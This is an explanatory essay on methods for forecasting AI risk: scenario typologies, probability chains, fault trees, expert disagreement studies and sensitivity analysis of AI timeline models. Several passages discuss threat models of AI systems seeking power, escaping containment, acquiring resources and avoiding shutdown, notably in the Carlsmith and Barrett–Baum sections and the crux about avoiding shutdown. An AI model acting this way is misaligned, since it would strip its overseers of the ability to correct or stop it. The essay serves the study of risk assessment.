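In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark instead describes twelve possible aftermaths of the race towards superintelligence. He classifies them mainly by outcome, such as whether superintelligence exists, whether humans survive and who is in control. In "Enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce wealth and technology. In "Zookeeper", a superintelligence keeps some people alive like zoo animals. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent another from being built, and in "1984", a human surveillance state bans research into superintelligence.

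This list covers scenarios that the Centre's nine parameters cannot, because none of those parameters concerns how a superintelligence would treat people once it was in charge. The list is also a good basis for asking people what future they want. The Government Office for Science recommends a similar exercise called backcasting, in which officials choose a preferred future and work backwards to the steps that could lead there.

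Outcomes are much less useful than premises as a guide to what to watch for, because different premises can lead to the same outcome. Tegmark's "Conquerors", in which AI takes control and gets rid of humanity, could follow from a single self-improving agent or from a collective like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, and someone who monitored only the first route would miss the second. People can also check premises much earlier. For example, they can measure whether AI has tripled the speed of research long before they can tell whether it will keep humans like zoo animals, as in Tegmark's "Zookeeper".

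In practice, the two kinds of typology overlap. The Centre counts guardrails as adequate only if they prevent misuse that would kill more than a million people, cause more than $100 billion in damage or shift election results by more than 3%. A scenario that starts from inadequate guardrails therefore already assumes much of its outcome. In the British set, labour displacement is both an input to the scenarios and a result of capability and adoption.

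A planner can use both by taking an outcome from one list and finding every combination of premises that could produce it. If 50 combinations lead to an outcome, preventing one of them will not prevent the outcome. But the number of combinations does not show how likely the outcome is, because a single combination can be more probable than 50 others together.

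## Putting probabilities on a chain of assumptions

To judge how likely an outcome is, a forecaster needs the probability of each combination of premises that leads to it. The *chain rule* gives the probability that several premises are all true. For three premises A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises holding. In an invented example, 60% of firms buy a contract assistant, 50% of those buyers let it cancel contracts without asking, and within a year 10% of those lose a contract they needed. The chance that this happens to a given firm is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3%. The 50% has to be the share among buyers. Perhaps only 35% of all managers would trust an assistant that far, but managers who buy one are mostly those who trust it, so using 0.35 would make the result too low.

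### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used the chain rule to estimate the probability that people permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. The table puts his premises in plainer words. In it, "such systems" means AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.

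| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
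| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product of the six probabilities matches Carlsmith's published figure of about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not revise the six probabilities in the report.

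The chain mixes different kinds of premises. The first is about capability. Carlsmith's doubts about the second are largely about architecture, since collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, much as Drexler expects. The third and fourth rely on the arguments about instrumental goals, but the fourth also assumes that people respond inadequately to earlier, smaller failures. The sixth is partly a value judgement, so someone who expected AI systems to create a good future without human control could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

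Suppose a reader thinks Carlsmith overestimates how readily AI systems will seek power, and halves the probability of the third premise to 20%. The final probability also halves, to 2.6%. Halving the fourth probability instead would have the same effect. But a reader who doubts that training produces power-seeking at all has reason to lower both, and halving both gives 1.3%.

Small changes to every premise add up quickly. If each rises by ten percentage points, except the sixth, which can only rise from 95% to 100%, the product is

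0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7%

If each probability falls by ten percentage points, the product is 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether their probability for the third premise is 30%, 40% or 50%, yet shifts of that size across the chain change the product by a factor of almost eight. Shifts in the lowest probabilities matter most, because a rise from 40% to 50% multiplies the product by 1.25, while a rise from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125.

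### Details that make a story believable

Adding a premise to a story often makes it more convincing but can never make it more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. This is an error, called the *conjunction fallacy*, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

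Professional forecasters have also rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that they may not have thought of themselves.

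Critics often argue that *AI 2027* is too detailed to be likely, because it gives months for events, numbers of AI copies and conversations between officials. If a story has 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

But that would also be true of an equally detailed story in which nothing much happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not claim that every detail would come true, and their conclusion does not depend on most of them. If it depends on only four of the 20, those four have a 41% chance of all being right. The criticism is fairer as a point about readers, who may finish the story more confident that people will lose control of AI because they can now picture how.

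One remedy is to count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% gave the second group the higher figure. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 futures in which a company automates AI research, then estimate how many involve people losing control by any route, and how many involve the route the story describes.

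### Steps that make an outcome look unlikely

A forecaster can also make an outcome look too improbable by dividing it into many steps. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this as an example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

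A single surprise doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, but the estimate didn't account for how surviving earlier stages changes the later chances. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. If the chances had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product would have been about 14%.

The same problem could affect Carlsmith's fifth premise. Anyone who learned that the first four were true would know that AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage and that earlier warnings had not prevented it. It is hard to imagine that world fully from this one. Carlsmith recognises this problem and adds two others. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the combined probability. The outcome can also happen even if some premises are false,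 for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Other writers give more weight to alternative routes to catastrophe. In a 2018 chapter, Kaj Sotala argued that AI catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough to cause it. For example, a system might become independent by escaping or because its owners release it for profit. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that many things have to go right for people to survive advanced AI, so survival, rather than disaster, is the outcome that depends on a chain of premises.

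Having several routes to an outcome can make it much more likely. If five independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. This calculation only works if the routes are independent. If all five require an AI system with dangerous goals, and the chance that anyone builds one is 10%, the chance of the outcome through these routes cannot exceed 10%. Soares's version can also suffer from the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten requirements for survival with an 80% chance each would put the chance of survival at about 11%, and listing more requirements would lower it further.

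Carlsmith replies that an argument with few steps can hide how much it requires, and that some events do depend on many conditions. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%. The shorter argument drops the requirement for strong incentives, so its probability should be at least as high as the 5.1% from the longer one, but he considers differences this small to be noise. The near-agreement is some reassurance that the number of steps did not determine his answer, though it is limited because he was already used to thinking in six premises. He also suggests adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six.

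### Joining routes in a fault tree

A *fault tree* can include both several steps and several routes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and the nuclear industry took it up later. Analysts put the accident at the top and work down through its possible causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. If two causes are independent,

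P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. At the tree's third level, six conditions must all hold. Superintelligence must be possible by this route, somebody must create the "seed" AI that starts the process, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred from acting on its unsafe goals.

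Some of the conditions can be met in more than one way. The seed AI, for instance, could be a new design or a brain emulation like Hanson's ems, which would require scanning, translation and simulation all to succeed.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values too uncertain, so the numbers in the next table are invented. Each row's probability applies only if the conditions above it hold.

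| Condition | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible by self-improvement | | 0.80 |
| Somebody creates a seed AI, by a new design (0.40) or by brain emulation (0.05) | 1 − 0.60 × 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Containment fails | | 0.50 |
| Safety measures before launch fail (0.40) *and* measures during self-improvement fail (0.50) | 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | | 0.90 |
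| Nothing deters it | | 0.90 |
| Catastrophe | Product of the rows | 0.028 |

The resulting chance of catastrophe is 2.8%. The fourth row assumes that either set of safety measures would be enough on its own, so both must fail for a catastrophe to happen. But an AI might need both careful design before launch and correction while it improves. Either failure would then be enough, so the gate changes to OR and the row's probability rises to 1 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. This raises the chance of catastrophe to 9.8%, although none of the basic estimates has changed.

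Barrett and Baum did not know which gate was right, so they labelled it "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability. If both are equally likely, the answer is 6.3%. Even specialists can easily confuse the gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but then restate this as requiring both failures.

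The calculation also changes when failures share a cause, as they do when two copies of the same model check each other's work. Suppose a mistaken theory of safe goals would defeat both sets of measures, so that whenever the measures before launch fail, the later ones fail too. Then the chance that both fail is 0.40, twice the figure in the table, and the chance of catastrophe doubles to 5.6%.

*Event trees* run in the opposite direction. An analyst starts with one event, such as the assistant trying to cancel the wrong contract, and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes both methods as ways to make AI risk analysis more rigorous. It finds that existing work on catastrophic AI risk often describes the actors, capabilities and pathways involved, but is hard to use directly for decisions such as which safeguard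 to fund first. A fault tree can help with such decisions because it identifies the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the accident. If one failure appears in every set, preventing it blocks every route to the accident in the tree.

### Asking what would change a forecast

We won't know whether most premises about 2070 or 2100 are true in time to guide decisions, so the Forecasting Research Institute looked for earlier events that would change people's estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. They then asked for events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot,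 and asked how much each event would change it. Each interview produced a small *conditional tree* of events leading to the final question.

The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters to estimate how likely each event was and how learning the answer would change their forecasts. A question's *value of information* is how far the answer would move a forecaster on average, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question therefore scores low if the event would greatly change the forecast but has almost no chance of happening.

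| Question | Share of uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | 6.3% |
| By 2030, do AI systems freeze assets, block voting or restrict movement for a sizeable part of a country's population? | 3.6% |
| Does revenue from deep learning reach a set level by 2030? | 1.7% |
| By 2050, do developers have to try to disable or destroy a costly AI after it seeks power? | 1.6% |
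| Best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting platforms | 0.3% |

The researchers compared 13 interview questions with ten popular ones, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. The interview questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best question would remove only about a sixteenth of the uncertainty, and it involves large-scale deaths, so governments would want an earlier warning. The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the experts also wanted to know whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. The ratings came from very few people, who made some of them in under a minute. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series, has since let anyone forecast four of the most informative questions.

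### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had also tried to find out why informed people disagree so strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what divides them. It took place in April and May 2023 and brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

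| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

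The two sides' estimates hardly converged. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. That estimate relies on participants' predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong.

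The questions whose answers would most change one group's views tended to have little effect on the other's. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking in practice. Near-term economic effects, the focus of many public arguments about AI, would not have changed either group's views much.

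Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The groups differ mainly over how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant field, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society will respond. The sceptics do not expect AI to stay weak, but they started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. A more careful version of Carlsmith's chain would therefore probably not persuade them.

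The 22 participants are a small and unusual sample. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned experts, while most of the sceptics were trained forecasters. The study therefore cannot separate beliefs about AI from habits of forecasting. A peer-reviewed journal published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), but the paper is still based on the same collaboration.

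Asking everyone the same conditional questions may also fail to reveal why they disagree, because people who disagree often see the world in different terms. The forum post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes this point and suggests taking another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. A sceptic who did this with Carlsmith's six premises might reject one of them outright, or she might accept each number but not the total, which would suggest that she distrusts the breakdown itself. Sarma and colleagues similarly want forecasters to establish whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, since more data would help mainly with disagreements about facts.

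### A range instead of a number

A single percentage can also hide how little a forecaster knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side has a star, two are blank, and the forecaster hasn't seen the other three, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both the lower figure, which it calls *belief*, and the upper one, which it calls *plausibility*. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, like the unseen sides, and not from chance, like the roll.

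When Carlsmith put low and high values into all six premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Drawing each premise's probability at random from between its low and high values gives a narrower range, because six low draws are rare. But independent draws make the range too narrow if his probabilities tend to be wrong in the same direction, for example because he is too pessimistic about people in general.

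## Varying assumptions in quantitative models

Carlsmith tested his estimate by trying low and high values for each premise. Forecasters can test a predicted date the same way if they first turn their premises into inputs to a calculation. They can then see which inputs change the date most and check whether anyone has measured those inputs.

### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, so it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. A forecaster expects AI to replace programmers when the horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate,

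months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

The horizon has to grow by a factor of 125, or about 7 doublings. That takes 28 months if each doubling takes 4 months, and 49 months if each takes 7. A forecaster who thinks the job requires a horizon of three working years would add 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months at the faster rate.

How much each input matters depends partly on how uncertain it is. In this example, a doubling time of 7 months instead of 4 adds 21 months to the wait, while tripling the required horizon adds only 6. But METR has measured past doubling times, whereas nobody has measured the horizon needed to replace a programmer. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wonders whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those horizons are more than 10 doublings apart, which adds 41 months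 at a doubling time of 4 months, about twice the delay from the slower doubling time.

*One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis* changes one input while holding the others fixed, so it can miss what happens when several inputs change together. The table gives the wait in months for twelve combinations.

| Doubling time | 500 hours required | 2,000 hours required | 6,000 hours required |
|---|---|---|---|
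| 3 months | 15 | 21 | 26 |
| 4 months | 20 | 28 | 34 |
| 5 months | 25 | 35 | 43 |
| 7 months | 35 | 49 | 60 |

In the table, changing both inputs lengthens the wait from 28 months to 60. This increase is 5 months more than the sum of their separate effects, 21 and 6 months, because the slower rate also applies to the extra doublings. Large models have too many inputs for a table like this, so modellers use *Monte Carlo simulation*. They draw every input at random from its range, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. The results form a probability distribution, which is only as reliable as the ranges and the assumptions about which inputs vary together.

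The calculation also leaves out a lot, including the possibilities that investment in computing power slows down and that AI speeds up AI research. The time horizon depends on the kind of task and the success rate required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a 90% horizon closer to hours or days on the same tasks.

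### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The timelines supplement to *AI 2027* used a more elaborate version of this calculation to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the supplement, expected the wait to be about three times as long as the other forecasters did. The scenario's dates were based on Kokotajlo's view. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that they were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that this median had moved later by publication.

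One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, attacked this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the predicted date hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

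If D is 6 months, a value chosen for illustration, going from a horizon of 15 minutes to 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings and 45 months. Starting from one second takes 23 doublings but only 55 months. A system 900 times less capable by this measure would therefore reach 2,000 hours only 10 months later, compared with almost five years later if the doubling time stayed at 6 months. The critique also argued that the accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly.

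Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but the group still prefers an accelerating curve. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and that a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will change, but it gives no reason to think that the change has already begun or that 10% is the right figure. Kokotajlo allows that the horizon might instead jump at an unknown date.

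Changing only the shape of the growth curve moved Kokotajlo's own forecast for full automation of coding by five years. In December 2025, assuming steady growth gave a date of 2034, or 2030 if growth kept to the recent pace of one doubling every four months. He doubted, though, that he should leave his other inputs unchanged. A horizon of a given length means something different if growth is steady, so the horizon required to replace programmers might change too. Varying one input at a time can't account for this kind of dependence between inputs.

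### Adding the feedback from AI to AI research

The December 2025 model is derived from the one in Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the computing power needed to train AGI. He then divided AI research into many tasks and let AI take over more of them as it improved. His settings produced a forecast of AGI in 2040. According to AI Futures Project, updating the model with recent data on computing power and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

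The newer model replaces the comparison with the brain with METR's time horizons. It connects them to research through a loop:

1. A company's researchers use computing power to run experiments, which lead to more efficient software.
2. Better software and more training computation raise *effective compute*, a measure that combines the two.
3. More effective compute produces AI that is better at coding and has better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
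4. This AI speeds up further research, and the loop repeats.

The loop slows down because new ideas become harder to find and because even perfect programmers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

The model's main outputs are dates for a series of milestones ending in artificial superintelligence. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* also matches the best human researchers' taste, which makes human researchers unnecessary.

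How fast the later milestones follow depends largely on b, the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. This ratio is calculated for a simplified case where only research taste improves. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. The *AI 2027* model had a b of about 0.7, while the median in the new model is 1.2. If, for illustration, the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 19 months with a b of 0.7 and 13 years with a b of 1.2. Progress in the full new model is faster than this because it also includes growing computing power and better coding. In 38% of its simulations b is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7.

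Nobody has observed b directly, so the group used the speed at which AI has passed through the human range on other measures to estimate how quickly research taste improves. It says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Some disagreement comes from outside the inputs. A reply on AI Futures Project's blog compares Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for the Automated Coder and attributes the biggest difference, apart from the model's parameters, to intuition about where progress in coding agents is heading.

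### What changed the forecasts

With Lifland's median inputs, the simpler version of the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031, and the group attributed parts of the five-year difference to several causes.

| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
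| New estimates for individual inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

The group attributes only 0.6 years of this directly to a new measurement, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than its earlier inputs had implied. Most of the change came from rebuilding the model. The largest revision partly fixed a bug and partly corrected a premise that the forecasters had not realised they were making. The old model assumed that if research speed doubled permanently, the rate at which software improves would also double permanently. But faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. *AI 2027* makes this point about later stages of progress. If research went 100 times as fast, it would reach in 18 to 37 days the limits that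 people would have reached in five to ten years.

A model's output can change without a matching change in its authors' opinions. In April 2025 the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown mistakes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about the new model contained substantial errors.

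In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The changes were partly due to new data, namely METR's revised tests and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, partly because of the new data and partly because they reanalysed older data.

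Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the simple formula, this brings his forecast forward by about 6 months at his new doubling time, and an accelerating curve would bring it forward by less. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the cut probably explains less than half of the shift. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and the update reports no such cut for him. Opus 4.6 influenced Kokotajlo's forecast twice, once as a new point on the trend and once as a reason to lower the requirement. Using it both ways isn't necessarily double counting, but another forecaster could accept METR's measurement and reject Kokotajlo's judgement that the requirement should be lower.

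By August the group had become dissatisfied with relying on time horizons alone. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It adds two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so a simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which give

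5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

The update discusses other possible values for each input. Changing one at a time gives the results below.

| Changed input | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 months |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in an internal Anthropic survey | 13 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
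| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 months |

The present uplift matters most. Researchers can already measure it, but the existing figures are far apart. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the help they get. A better study of today's engineers could therefore narrow this forecast more than further argument about what full automation requires would.

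Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave roughly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were more independent, but all three use the same model of research and computing power, and each forecaster chose the inputs for all three. The update acknowledges that subconscious bias may have influenced those choices, though the forecasters tried to make them before looking at the results. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his uplift inputs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions challenge the core assumptions of influential AI models and publish transparent sensitivity analyses, as happens in climate modelling.

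Before the August update, the group had never settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some members had assumed they did not. The update also made all the forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects a slowdown should therefore expect later dates than the group gives, even if she accepts every input.

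### Assumptions inside the measurements

Forecasting models treat METR's time horizons as data, but each horizon is estimated from a fitted curve. The best systems succeed at so many tasks that their horizons depend on how the curve extends beyond the longest tasks tested.

Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 65% of 16-hour tasks. The kind of curve METR uses then gives a 50% horizon of 49 hours. If the system succeeded on 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon would nearly triple, to 141 hours. Kokotajlo also notes that, with this fitting method, a system that gets better at some group of tasks may end up with a shorter horizon.

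METR examined such effects in March 2026 in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and a fix that month lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. By itself, a 20% lower present horizon delays a forecast by only a third of a doubling, or about six weeks at the faster rate. A change in the trend can have a larger effect. METR's January figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, imply a doubling time of 3.7 months. If only the later figure fell by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 4.3 months, which would add about four months over seven doublings.

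### Wages and the hardest human task

Economic forecasts can depend heavily on a premise that existing data can't test. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model work as a collection of tasks that differ in complexity. Machines take over more complex tasks as computing power grows. The eventual effect on wages depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit.

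A small version of such an economy shows why. It has one worker and K machines. A share a of tasks is automated, and on those tasks a machine does as much as a person. Tasks are hard to substitute for each other, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. With one common way of writing this down, output Y and the wage w are

Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

w = ((1 − a) × Y)²

as long as the worker earns more on the tasks that machines can't do. A wage of 1 is what the worker would earn with no machines at all. The numbers in the table are invented.

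| Share of tasks automated | Machines | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 12 | 5.2 |
| 87.5% | 100 | 28.8 |
| 100% | Any number | 1.0 |

Automation alone lowers the wage from 2.6 to 1.5, because fewer tasks are left for the worker. With more machines, the wage rises to 5.2, because their output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

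If some human tasks are always too complex for machines, and enough of them remain, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually do all of them, and a worker is worth no more than one extra machine. The human brain is finite, which suggests a maximum, but people have repeatedly found new kinds of work after machines took over the old ones. Rising wages would not show which assumption is right, because in the table wages rise most just before they collapse.

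### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Planners can sometimes improve a plan without knowing which combination of inputs is right. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, RAND, 2003) sets out a method for this called *robust decision making*, which starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run a model with hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs and record where the plan fails to meet its goals. They then look for a simple description of the failures, such as "whenever demand grows quickly and rainfall is low". Planners use this description to revise the plan, then test it again.

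Suppose a government wants licensing rules in place before AI can replace programmers, and needs 36 months to write and pass them. The plan fails in nine of the twelve combinations in the table of waits at the start of this section. It fails whenever the horizon doubles every four months or faster, and whenever AI needs a horizon of only 500 hours. If the government can introduce simpler interim rules within 24 months, the plan fails in only three combinations, all with a doubling time of four months or less.

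Officials who disagree about which row of the table is right can still agree that the interim rules help. They also know to watch the speed of doubling, since the remaining failures all require it to be rapid. But nine failures in twelve does not mean a 75% chance of failure, and interim rules have drawbacks if progress is slow, so the officials still have to decide how much protection against the fast cases is worth. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AGI, making plans that hold up across a range of futures.

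### What varying the inputs leaves out

Every combination in that table assumes that time horizons keep doubling. No doubling time or required horizon would make progress stop at 200 hours, so a plan that passes all twelve tests could still fail if progress stopped there. Varying a model's inputs can produce only the futures that its equations allow. Doubt about the equations themselves is called *structural uncertainty*.

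Revisions to the AI Futures Project's model show how much a forecast can change when the model's structure changes. The December 2025 model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the median date from the simpler model released earlier in 2025. Running either version thousands of times would have produced a wide range of dates, but would not have shown how far the next version would move them. Until August 2026, every simulation also let a company apply new algorithms to its AI without taking time to retrain it, and changing the inputs could not correct that.

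In *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*, Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues argue that adding detail does not solve the problem. They cite Google Flu Trends, which tried to predict flu outbreaks from people's searches. Google withdrew it after it was found to have picked up spurious correlations, and researchers later showed that a model with two parameters predicted outbreaks better. Derbyshire and colleagues also point out that models usually assume stable relationships, but people often use models to justify policies that change those relationships. If a government restricted computing power because of a forecast, a trend measured before the restrictions would no longer be a reliable guide.

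Forecasters can account for some doubts about a model's structure by treating them as extra inputs. In the August update, Brendan Halstead thought the model underestimated how much AI would speed up the production of computer chips. He therefore limited the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Each simulation was randomly assigned a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit. He also suspected that research has bottlenecks the model omits, so in a quarter of the simulations he set a six-month minimum for the same period.

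This works only for omissions that someone has thought of, so Lifland relies on judgement for the rest. In December 2025 he moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's result of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which it leaves out.

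## Checking assumptions against events

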